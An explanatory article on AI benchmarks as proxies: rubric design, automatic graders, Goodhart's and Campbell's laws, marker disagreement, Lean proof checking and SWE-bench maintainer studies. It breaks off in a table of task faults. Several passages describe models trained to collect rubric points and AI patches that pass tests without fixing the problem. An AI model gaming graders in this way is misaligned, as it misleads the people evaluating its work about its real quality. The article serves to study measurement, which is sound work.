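# Benchmarks as proxies: when grading a task automatically makes the grade meaningless

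## What does an automatic grade stand in for?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a fixed scoring method, that people use to compare AI systems. A typical benchmark has a few hundred or a few thousand questions and produces a single score, such as 70%. Researchers cite these scores when they argue that one model reasons better than another, and companies publish them when they release a product.

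A benchmark score is nearly always a proxy, meaning something people measure in place of what they care about because it is easier to measure. A lawyer's test score, for example, is a proxy for the legal work that clients pay for. An automatic grader, which is any procedure that scores work without a person reading it, makes the proxy easy enough to compute thousands of times a day. How much the score still means depends on which parts of the original activity it leaves out, and following a single piece of work through to its score is enough to show what gets lost.

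### From a client's question to a percentage

Suppose a shopkeeper writes to a solicitor to ask whether to stop paying rent, because the shop's roof has leaked since March and the landlord ignores every call. A good solicitor reads the lease, asks whether the client wants to stay in the shop or leave, and finds out what the client has already put in writing. The solicitor then has to warn, in words a worried person will take in, that a tenant who withholds rent may lose the lease even if the roof leaks.

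To turn this into a benchmark, someone first has to decide what "good legal advice" means. The quality that a test's makers mean to measure is called the construct. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) borrow a distinction from the social sciences between everything people might mean by a concept and the definition that researchers choose for their study. A benchmark builder might define good legal advice as advice that "spots the legal issues and states the law correctly". That definition is sensible, but it already leaves out whether the client wants to stay.

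In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers read 445 articles from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 that introduced language-model benchmarks. About 78% of the articles defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, and the reviewers classed nearly half of those definitions as contested.

Our builder next writes 100 questions, each with the facts in a tidy paragraph and the relevant lease clause attached. The system under test cannot phone the client and never has to notice that a fact is missing. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took their questions solely from datasets that happened to be available. Questions chosen for convenience can share features that nobody considered. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its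 setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good result would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

The system then produces an output, usually one text per question. This leaves out whatever a solicitor would do after sending the letter, such as finding out on the phone that the client misread it. This step can also add an irrelevant requirement. About a fifth of the reviewed benchmarks required a structured format, such as JSON (a notation for passing data between programs), so a model can lose marks for a misplaced bracket even when its legal answer is correct.

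Now the scoring rule. Say the builder writes a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader checks one by one and adds up:

| Criterion | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Finds the landlord's duty to repair | 3 |
| Warns that withholding rent may cost the client the lease | 3 |
| Suggests a formal letter to the landlord | 2 |
| Uses plain language | 2 |

One reply finds the duty, suggests the letter and is beautifully written, but it tells the shopkeeper to stop paying at once. It scores 7 out of 10. Another finds the duty and gives the warning, but it scores 6 because its prose is dense and it doesn't mention a letter. Although each line of the rubric is reasonable, adding up the points lets good writing and a suggested letter make up for advice that could lose the client the shop.

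Averaging scores across questions hides differences in the same way. A model that earns 7 out of 10 points on each of 100 questions averages 70%. So does a model that earns full marks on 70 questions and nothing on the other 30. A law firm would want to know which one it was getting. The average also doesn't show how much of the gap between two models is due to chance in which questions the builder wrote. Only 16% of the benchmarks in the review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

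The last step is to go from the score to a claim about the model. "The model is good at legal advice" claims more than "The model earned 70% of the points on these 100 questions", because it also covers leases the builder never saw, clients who leave out half the facts, and all the parts of the job that the earlier steps left out. The broader claim may still be true, but it needs evidence beyond the score. In the review, 53.4% of the articles offered some evidence that their benchmark measured the ability it was named for.

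### The main kinds of automatic grader

A grader still has to apply the rubric above. Most automatic grading in AI uses one of five kinds of grader, which differ in how much interpretation the scoring involves.

- An answer key is a stored list of correct answers. The grader compares the output with the key and awards the point if they match. GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school word problems, works like this. For the shopkeeper, the builder would have to shrink the question to something like "May the tenant lawfully withhold rent? Yes or no."
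- A test suite runs a computer program on chosen inputs and checks the results. It never examines how the program works, so a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried.
- A proof checker, such as the program Lean, verifies every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. Once a proof passes, what remains for a person to ask is mostly whether the formal statement expresses the theorem that people had in mind.
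- An AI grader with a rubric is a language model that receives the output and the list of criteria and decides which criteria the output meets. The research literature calls the technique "LLM-as-a-judge". The prompt may include a model answer for reference, and the grader can return an explanation along with the marks.
- An AI grader can also make pairwise comparisons. It receives two replies to the same question and picks the better one. Many such picks produce a ranking, a method known as comparative judgment. The top of the ranking is better than the rest in the grader's eyes, which leaves open whether any of the replies is good enough to send.

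Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching against an answer key for at least part of the score, while 17.1% used AI graders and 13.0% used ratings by people. The reviewed articles stop at 2024, so the share using AI graders has probably grown since. The shopkeeper's letter shows why benchmarks use AI graders. A good reply doesn't have to match a particular string, and it can't be tested by running it on an input or checked in a formal language.

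### A scale that reads five kilos too high

A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is consistent but wrong. If a person who weighs 70 kilos steps on it ten times, it will show 75 every time.

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent gradings give the same score. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports what people take a score to mean. Chehbouni and colleagues link reliability to random error and validity to systematic error. Random error scatters repeated measurements, so averaging more of them reduces it. Systematic error pushes every measurement the same way, so averaging even a thousand readings from a miscalibrated scale doesn't remove it.

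Reliability is easy to check because it only takes a second grading. Bean and colleagues had a second reviewer go over 46 of their articles, chosen at random. Agreement between the two reviewers averaged 0.524, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is moderate, so the percentages from their review are best read as approximate. For AI graders, Chehbouni and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly studied reliability, such as whether marks change when someone rewords the prompt, and have studied validity much less.

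A scale that always reads five kilos too high can still show whether a diet is working, because the error cancels when one reading is subtracted from another, but it can't be used to dose a medicine by body weight. Benchmark scores can likewise support one claim and not another, so it makes little sense to call a benchmark "valid" without saying for what.

A constant error is the mildest kind. A scale that adds five kilos to everyone still ranks people correctly by weight. If it added five kilos only for tall people, it would put some people in the wrong order, though its readings would be just as repeatable. An AI grader that reliably adds a point for long replies has this more serious fault.

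### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

So far we have assumed that nobody is trying to get a high score. Three often-quoted statements from the social sciences are about what happens when people do try. They make different claims, though writers on AI often treat them as a single law.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical pattern that has held so far "will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it to control something. The Reserve Bank of Australia lists his paper *Problems of Monetary Management*, written for a conference the bank held in Sydney in July 1975, as the first reference to the law.

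*Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart's own account of the episode, describes how central banks in the early 1970s wanted to control inflation and looked for an easier intermediate target. Each tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had so far moved most steadily with people's incomes in cash terms. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property bust could explain some of that, but the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted. Goodhart meant his remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" and says it rested on limited observation, without deeper analysis. It was not strong evidence for a law, particularly since a measure picked for its excellent record is likely to perform somewhat worse afterwards even if nobody targets it.

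The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a related idea from evaluating government programmes. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he presented in 1974, states two "pessimistic laws". The more people rely on a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the stronger the "corruption pressures" on it become, and the more likely it is to damage the very activity it was supposed to track.

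Campbell's examples show the difference between corrupting an indicator and corrupting the process it measures. In Texarkana, contractors taught undereducated children for a fee that depended on each pupil's gain in test scores. They corrupted the indicator by teaching the answers to items on the final test. When caught, they argued that they had met the agreed goal of raising scores on that one test. Police departments were under pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solve. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, including some that, Campbell reports, the burglar had probably not committed. This corrupted both the clearance rate and the justice process. Campbell conceded that the evidence was mostly anecdotal.

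The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the best-known version in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an essay on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was restating a formulation by Keith Hoskin, and had examinations in mind. As everyone comes to expect an upper-second-class degree, employers learn less from it about any one graduate, even if no one cheats. Similarly, when every leading model scores in the high nineties on a benchmark, the scores become less useful for telling those models apart.

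Goodhart's statement is about a relationship between two quantities that fails when someone uses one to steer the other. Campbell's is about institutions, and is the only one of the three that includes damage to the activity itself. Strathern's covers any measure and is the most absolute. Goodhart wrote "tend to" and Campbell described a pressure that grows with use, but Strathern wrote that the measure stops being good. Taken literally, that is too strong. A bathroom scale still works after its owner decides to lose weight, as long as the owner doesn't cheat by leaning on the sink.

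### Two ways for a grade to become meaningless

None of the three statements applies to a proxy that was worthless from the start. For example, the builder of the legal benchmark might count how many statutes each reply cites. If careless solicitors cite as many as careful ones, the count was unrelated to quality even before anyone tried to raise it.

The rubric is different because its criteria are signs of care in ordinary legal work. Solicitors' letters that mention the landlord's duty to repair and suggest a formal letter are probably better than average in other respects too, because both points tend to come from someone who read the lease properly. Once a developer trains a model to earn rubric points, the sentence about the duty to repair appears in every reply, whether or not the rest deserves trust, so it is no longer a sign of care. Campbell thought school tests could likewise be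 valuable indicators under normal teaching but lost that value once scores became the goal.

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) likewise treats finding a metric closer to the true goal as one of two distinct but connected problems. A well-chosen metric can still fail once it is in use.

*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) works out a simple case of a proxy that is sound until people try to game it. A statistician fits a prediction formula to honest past data and publishes it. Future applicants, say for a loan, want a high prediction and can inflate the figures they report. Suppose one figure has weight β in the formula, and inflating it by an amount *a* costs the applicant (c/2)a². The applicant gains βa in predicted score, so the best choice is a = β/c, and the prediction comes out too high by β²/c. The weight is squared because a larger weight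 leads applicants to inflate the figure more and also makes each unit of inflation raise the prediction more.

If faking takes every applicant the same effort, c, everyone's prediction rises by the same amount. The ranking stays the same, and if c is known, the statistician can correct the formula by subtracting a constant, as with the bathroom scale. If faking takes some applicants less effort than others, the ranking changes too. Adding one more sentence that matches a rubric line takes a language model almost no effort.

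The two failures call for different checks. A builder can expose the useless count of statutes before publishing anything by asking experienced solicitors to read a sample of ordinary replies and comparing their opinions with the scores. The rubric would rightly pass that check. But the sample would contain no replies from a system trained on the rubric, so the check would not show whether the scores are reliable for such a system. To test that, the solicitors have to read replies written to score well.

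## Why are some human activities hard to put a number on?

Checking a legal benchmark against the opinions of experienced solicitors assumes that they can recognise good advice. Usually they can, but they can't always explain how, and two of them may disagree about the same piece of advice. Philosophers and education researchers have given several explanations of why quality in such work is hard to measure. Some apply only to grading by written criteria, while others apply to any single number, whoever produces it.

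### Quality that experts can't spell out

Most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Michael Polanyi used such cases in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) to argue that "we can know more than we can tell". He called this kind of knowledge "tacit knowledge".

In a 1962 paper, Polanyi explained why it is so hard to put what we know into words. We know some things by attending to them, and others only by relying on them while we attend to something else. Someone reading a letter relies on the words while attending to what the letter means. Polanyi argued that a detail we rely on loses its meaning when we turn our full attention to it, much as a word starts to look strange when we stare at it.

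A senior solicitor might sense from the order of the letter's points, and from what it leaves out, that its writer understood the shopkeeper's position. If asked for a rubric, the solicitor will list whatever is easy to attend to separately, such as the landlord's duty to repair, and may leave out most of what produced the impression.

This is an argument against relying on written criteria. The solicitor can still give the letter 8 out of 10 without explaining why, but that score might be unsound, because a prejudice can be as hard to put into words as an insight.

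### Criteria that turn up during the marking

Written criteria can be inadequate even when markers can say what they value. In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, Sadler (2009) considers open-ended university work such as essays, where two very different pieces can be equally good. A marker sometimes notices a quality that matters a great deal to a particular essay but isn't among the published criteria. Counting it breaks an implicit promise to students that only those criteria matter, but ignoring it produces the wrong grade.

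Quality is hard to score even with a long list of criteria. Published rubrics for essays commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, and Sadler once collected more than 50 but the list was still incomplete. Criteria also interact. Six criteria form 15 pairs, and any pair may matter in a way that neither criterion does alone. In a legal letter, for example, a confident tone is good where the law is settled but bad where it is doubtful, so no fixed number of points for confidence would be right.

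As a result, markers find some essays brilliant even though they aren't outstanding on every criterion, and others mediocre even though they do well on every one. Sadler reports that markers commonly go back and adjust the separate marks until the total matches their overall impression. Anyone reading the marking sheet would then think the grade came from the separate marks, when the markers had changed those marks to fit the grade.

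Sadler calls the underlying fault indeterminacy, meaning that a fixed list of criteria and a rule for adding them up can't give every essay the right grade, however carefully markers apply them. More information can resolve uncertainty but not indeterminacy. Sadler's evidence comes from conversations with academics, so it doesn't show how often the problem changes a grade. Sadler also makes an exception for technical designs that only need to be correct, efficient and robust. A sorting algorithm is closer to that kind of work than a letter to a worried tenant is.

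### Values with no common scale

Even if a marker could list every relevant quality, adding them up would require a rate for trading one against another, such as how much clarity makes up for a given lack of thoroughness. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that no such rate exists for some values.

Raz gives the example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, neither of which seems better. If the two were exactly equal, any small improvement to the legal career, such as slightly higher pay, would make it the better choice. But most people would still not consider it better.

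Suppose A is the legal career, A+ is the same career with the pay rise, and B is the musical career. The three judgments are that A+ is better than A, B is not better than A, and A+ is not better than B. If each career has a score *s*, the first two judgments require s(A+) > s(A) and s(A) ≥ s(B). Then s(A+) > s(B), which contradicts the third judgment, so no set of scores can represent all three.

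Raz concluded that the careers are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good either. The philosopher Ruth Chang agrees that neither is better and that they aren't equal, but thinks they can still be compared. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang argues that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In one argument, Chang compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. A talentless painter is clearly less creative than Mozart, and a series of slightly better painters could lead from that painter up to Michelangelo. It seems implausible that one small step in the series would make comparison with Mozart impossible, so Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, though neither is more creative and they aren't equally creative.

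Arguments from small steps deserve some suspicion, since a similar one leads to the false conclusion that a heap of sand stays a heap however many grains are removed one at a time. The philosopher John Broome has argued that in such cases it is merely vague which option is better. Another possibility is that one career is better but we don't know which. Only in that last case could there be a correct exact score, even if nobody had found it.

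### Disputes about the word itself

Raz's chooser knows what makes a legal or musical career good, but in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie described cases where people disagree about what they are praising. For example, people use the word "art" to praise a complex achievement, and they can reasonably differ over which parts of it matter most. One critic values a painting's form and another what it expresses. Each knows that the other uses the word differently, but still argues that their own use is right.

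"Good legal reasoning" looks like what Gallie called an essentially contested concept. Some lawyers value fidelity to precedent, while others value a just result in the case at hand. A benchmark builder can pick one definition and measure it well, but those who hold the other will rightly say that the score doesn't answer their question. It is harder to show that a concept is essentially contested than to show that people disagree about it, because some long arguments end once people notice that they meant different things.

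### Results that come late or depend on luck

Counting a lawyer's wins is a poor substitute for expert opinion when grading written arguments to a court. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain why in *JudgmentBench*, a collection of legal tasks marked by practising lawyers. The outcome also depends on the facts, the law and the judge's preferences, so a strong brief can lose and a weak one can win. A method that predicted the winner well might be measuring the strength of the case rather than the quality of the brief.

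Other results take years to appear. A tenant may not discover that a lease's repair clause was badly drafted until the roof leaks in the eighth year, and if it never leaks, nobody will discover the mistake.

### Why institutions count anyway

The historian Theodore Porter, in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), traces the demand for numbers to distrust. Experts with secure authority can rely on their own judgment, but those who face suspicious outsiders turn to rules and calculations, which leave less room for favouritism and for accusations of it.

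One of Porter's cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers. From 1936, the law required the benefits of federal flood-control projects to exceed their costs. When railways, electricity companies and rival agencies disputed the Corps's figures, it adopted increasingly uniform rules for calculating them. British actuaries in the 1850s, who were more confident in their standing, told a parliamentary committee that no formula could replace an actuary's judgment of whether an insurance company was sound.

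Universities seem to fit Porter's account. Sadler says that they moved from overall marking towards lists of criteria in the mid-1990s, and that supporters of the change wanted grading to look less arbitrary and to be transparent to students. A rubric can do this, and settle a complaint about a grade, even if it measures the quality of the essay poorly.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen draws on Porter in *The Limits of Data* (2024) to explain what information numbers leave out so that people in different settings can use them. A teacher's comments on an essay make sense to the student, who attended the same classes. A registrar can't average them, and an employer can't compare them with comments from another university. Both can use a letter grade because it omits anything that only someone from the class would understand. On this view, better data collection couldn't prevent the loss, because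 the grade is portable only if it leaves out the context.

Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) describes how such numbers can change what people value. Someone takes up exercise for health and pleasure, buys a step counter, and after a while cares mainly about the step count. Nguyen calls this value capture, in which a person's rich and subtle values give way to a simplified, usually numerical version supplied by an institution or a device. It differs from the corruption that Campbell described, because the Texarkana contractors may well have known that teaching the test answers wasn't education, while a captured teacher would no longer see the difference. Nguyen relies on examples and other people's research, so the paper shows how capture can happen better than it shows how common it is.

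### Two committees for the same papers

If quality in some fields is hard to measure, experts who judge the same work separately should often disagree. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has tested this twice on its own reviewers.

In 2014, the conference's programme chairs sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the results for the 166 papers that completed the process:

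| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The two committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would have disagreed on 37.5%. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted. That share is a rough estimate because so few papers were accepted, and Cortes and Lawrence put the plausible range at about 38% to 64%.

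*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports on the larger 2021 experiment, in which two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. A lottery would have produced 35.1% disagreement. Again, about half of the accepted papers would have been different with another committee. The 23.0% figure counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the rate is 26.6%.

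Many of the disagreements between the two committees were close calls. Committees had marked some decisions as borderline, and when Beygelzimer and colleagues counted these as agreements, the disagreement rate fell to 16.0%. They also surveyed the people who had run the committees, and 48% of the answers described a paper that could have gone either way. But on 24 papers, both committees were unanimous and reached opposite decisions.

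The committees agreed least on which papers to pick for special presentation. One picked 29 and the other 25, with only 3 in common, which is barely better than chance. They also considered how many people a paper would interest, so their choices weren't purely about quality. When Cortes and Lawrence looked up citations seven years later, they found that reviewers' scores had essentially no correlation with citations among accepted papers (0.05), but a correlation of 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they could trace. Accepted papers cover a narrow range of scores, which would weaken any correlation, and citations are only a proxy for influence. Still, both results suggest that reviewers are better at spotting weak papers than at choosing among good ones.

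More recent evidence is indirect. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public review scores to simulate second committees for ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, from 2017 to 2025. It estimated a split-decision rate of 20–25%, with no robust trend. The true rate may be higher, because when Huang tested the method against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, it gave 21.9%, while the real committees had split on 26.6%.

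### One exam answer, sixteen marks

Disagreement about research papers is perhaps unsurprising, since they are meant to be new, but a beginners' law exam ought to be easier to mark. Hufeld (2024), in *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* ("every marking, a different grade"), asked 23 people to each mark ten of 15 real student answers to one practice exam in German administrative law. Each answer was marked by 15 or 16 people on the German scale, which runs from 0 to 18 with a pass at 4.

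The gap between an answer's highest and lowest marks averaged 6.47 points. One answer received marks ranging from 4 to 14. Four answers had failing average marks, but 27 of the 61 marks they received were passes.

The 6.47-point gap is between the highest and lowest marks from about 16 graders, so a student with two graders should expect a smaller gap. The marks for a typical answer had a standard deviation of 1.85. If they follow a bell curve, two randomly chosen graders would differ by about two points on average. Assuming the same kind of curve, Hufeld calculates that only 42% of marks would fall within one point of an answer's average.

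The graders were volunteers, some perhaps marking for the first time, and they had a model solution but no common marking scheme. Hufeld warns against applying the results to the state examinations that decide German lawyers' careers. Hufeld names two likely causes, uncertainty about what legal ability is and about what each grade requires. The first sounds like Gallie's problem, while clearer instructions might reduce the second.

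### How much of this is noise?

Hufeld assumes, for the purposes of analysis, that experts make random errors that average out over enough marks, and so treats an answer's average mark as the best estimate of its true one. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer et al., 2026), a benchmark for German law, cites the same experiment to support a different conclusion, that legal grading is a spread of plausible expert judgments with no single correct mark.

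Some of the variation in Hufeld's data looks like ordinary error. Two graders who marked the same ten answers averaged 8.4 and 4.7, and a constant difference in strictness is easy to subtract. On the answer with marks from 4 to 14, ten of the 16 marks were 7, 8 or 9, so the graders weren't split into two camps. Hufeld calculates that the standard deviation would have to fall to about 0.6 for 90% of grades to lie within one point of the average. Averaging *n* independent marks divides the standard deviation by √n, so each answer would need about ten graders.

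It is a large assumption that reviewers' opinions are independent. Cortes and Lawrence modelled each NeurIPS score as the sum of three parts: the quality that reviewers of a paper agree on, the reviewer's general strictness, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. Once they removed strictness, the shared part had a variance of 1.28 and the personal part 1.27, so about half of the remaining variation came from individual opinion. If those opinions were independent, the average scores of two three-person committees should correlate at 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55, so averaging removed less disagreement than the model predicts. Reviewers on the same committee may influence one another, and Huang warns that a model of this kind then attributes their agreement to the quality of the paper.

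Averaging works well for tacit knowledge, since graders can give marks without explaining them. It also reduces the effect of luck if there are many comparable cases, but it can't make late results arrive sooner. It can't correct for a criterion missing from a rubric, because every grader who follows the rubric leaves it out. If two groups of lawyers mean different things by good reasoning, the average depends on how many of each are on the panel. And where values have no common scale, the average is a compromise between different ways of weighing them, none of which is the correct one.

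### Measuring as reducing uncertainty

Douglas Hubbard, a consultant on decision analysis, thinks people call things unmeasurable because they expect too much of measurement. In *How to Measure Anything* (2007), he defines measurement as a reduction in uncertainty, expressed as a quantity and based on observation. A measurement can be worth having even if it leaves a wide range of possible values.

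Hubbard's "rule of five" shows how little data a measurement can require. If a researcher picks five solicitors at random and asks each for a mark, the chance that all five marks are above the median for the whole profession is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. The chance that all five are below it is the same. The probability that the profession's median lies between the lowest and highest of the five marks is therefore 1 − 2/32, or 93.75%.

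This is a good answer to anyone who thinks tacit knowledge or luck makes measurement hopeless. Five solicitors don't have to explain their marks, and a lawyer's results over 200 similar cases are evidence of skill even though the facts may decide any one of them. It also weakens Sadler's objection, because a rubric that misses some good essays may still separate most good ones from most bad ones. But Sadler's markers want the right grade for the essay in front of them, and applying the same rubric more precisely won't help with that.

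Hubbard's definition of measurement applies only when there is something to be uncertain about. The five solicitors can tell us what the profession thinks of a letter, but not whether the profession is right. If the lawyer's career and the clarinettist's are incommensurable, observation can't show which is better, because there is no fact to find. Hubbard would sensibly ask people what they mean by a contested concept and which decision depends on it. Each meaning can then be measured, but someone still has to choose between them.

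### Ranking without scoring

A marker who can't decide whether a letter deserves a 6 or a 7 may easily tell that it is better than another. Yang and colleagues found that lawyers were far better at ranking documents in the intended order of quality when they compared them in pairs than when they scored them with rubrics. Comparison solves Polanyi's problem and most of Sadler's, because readers can use knowledge they can't put into words and judge each document as a whole, without anyone fixing the criteria in advance.

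Yang and colleagues deliberately built differences in quality into their documents. When candidates are close in quality, as with the papers that NeurIPS chose for special presentation, experts may not agree on a ranking either. Ranking also doesn't help with luck or delay if people rank results, since the worse brief may have won.

Raz's argument applies directly to comparisons. A reader forced to choose between two letters that are on a par will pick one, and the final list will rank it higher as if it were better. Letting readers answer "neither" would avoid this, but the list would then leave some letters unranked relative to each other. Gallie's problem also remains. Lawyers who value precedent may rank the same letters differently from those who value a just result, and collecting more comparisons from both groups would only make the difference clearer.

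## Does passing a benchmark show that the work is good?

Proofs are the best case for automatic grading because a proof is either valid or not, and a computer can often check which. A pass is strong evidence that the work is good, because the check tests for nearly everything we want from a proof. Letters are harder to grade this way, since two lawyers can rank the same ones differently without either being wrong.

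### When the check is almost the goal

In Lean, the proof checker, people write a theorem and its proof in code, and a small core program called the kernel checks the steps. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that this relieves a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result.

If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement is true unless the kernel has a bug. Lean's developers published a postmortem on one such bug in August 2026, but anyone can export a proof and recheck it with a separate program. Neither check shows whether the formal statement matches what its author meant.

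This question became pressing in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, explains how to read such code. Its first example is a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The faulty version replaces "positive whole numbers" with "natural numbers". It looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

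That mistake is harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is true but easier than intended is more dangerous. If someone excluded zero but accidentally fixed n at 3, Lean would accept a proof of a special case that mathematicians settled long before the full theorem.

Saying that a paper "comes with Lean code" can also mislead readers about what the code covers. Xena counts about 38 of OpenAI's 290 results with code, or 13%, where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered more, and a gap in the code doesn't make the paper wrong. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers over a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

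A mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare the formal statement with the intended one easily, but some statements are enormous. One example is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The company Axiom announced a checked proof of this theorem, whose formal statement depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had heard of nobody who had carefully checked all the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional cases on the list. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof exists, because a mistake in one would probably leave a real group off the list, making the theorem false and unprovable.

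A correct proof can still be poor work. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are sympathetic to a large effort to put mathematics into Lean, but warn that a poorly done one would probably do lasting damage. Later mathematicians have to build on the project's definitions and library code, but Lean's kernel checks only whether the proofs are valid.

Lean can also check software. Leonardo de Moura (2026), Lean's creator, describes in *Lean* how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The new version passed the library's test suite, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input, which no test suite can do. Compression suits this treatment because its main requirement, that unpacking a compressed file returns the original, is easy to state. It is much harder to define formally what makes code easy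 for the next programmer to change.

### Four maintainers and 296 patches

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source software projects. An AI agent receives a report or request along with the project's code and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The grader then runs tests that came with the original human fix.

Maintainers, the people responsible for a project, use a different standard. When a programmer submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the official version. Maintainers care whether the change works, but also whether it is readable, follows the project's conventions and doesn't break anything else.

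A study from March 2026 compared the two standards. The researchers recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), Sphinx (a documentation generator) and pytest (a testing tool). The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests covering 95 of the benchmark's tasks. The tests had passed 265 of them, and the researchers used the other 31 to check whether the tests were rejecting good work. The pull requests came from five models dating from mid-2024 to autumn 2025.

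The researchers also included 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier. They didn't tell the maintainers which patches came from people. If maintainers were perfectly consistent, they would have accepted all 47, but they accepted only 68%. Like the conference committees that disagreed over the same papers, the maintainers didn't always agree with earlier reviewers.

To allow for this, the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The test scores needed no adjustment, because every human patch passes the tests.

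On this scale, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after allowing for inconsistent maintainers.

The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, and the study's published error margins don't include that uncertainty. A standard calculation puts the true rate between about 54% and 80%. At those extremes, the model in the example would score 63% or 43% rather than 50%. But the two published gaps imply that maintainers would merge about 23% of all patches, on average, while 58% passed the tests. Even with a baseline of 54%, the gap would be about 16 points.

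To check whether the maintainers were just being fussy about details, the researchers also used a more lenient standard. It counted a patch as good enough if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the AI patches still scored far below their test results.

Some of the rejected patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code, and some didn't fix the reported problem even though they passed every test. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that failed at their main purpose. Most of the improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models in this area.

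The study doesn't rule out that AI agents can write code maintainers would accept. Each agent had one attempt per task, while a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. The researchers also think better instructions could fix many of the problems. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally use, and some may have recognised the human patches, which would have raised the 68% baseline and made the AI patches look worse by comparison.

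The newest model tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so we can't tell from the results how today's models would do. The researchers estimated that test scores were rising about 10 points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rates, but the evidence was weak. When they included only models that were the best available at release, the estimate fell to 4 points, with a standard error of 12.

In a smaller study from August 2025, researchers gave 18 tasks from two other projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the tests on 38% of them. The researchers read 15 of its patches and judged that none was ready to merge. The four that had passed the tests were real progress, but each still needed an estimated 26 minutes of work, on tasks that took people 1.3 hours on average.

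### When the tests are wrong

The March study counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. This seems reasonable, because the 31 failing patches covered 27 tasks, and only one task had a patch that failed the tests but that maintainers would have accepted.

Tests aren't always this fair to good work. OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified no longer gave a useful signal because of design flaws and contamination (models having seen the test material during training). It encouraged others to use SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

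OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of those tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as possibly faulty, and AI agents investigated them by running tests and reading the projects' code. After a researcher reviewed the agents' findings, 200 tasks were judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five experienced engineers looked at each flagged task, and the count was 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

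The audit found four main kinds of fault. They are easier to see in a made-up task, which asks for a function that rejects negative numbers:

| Fault | What it might look like | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
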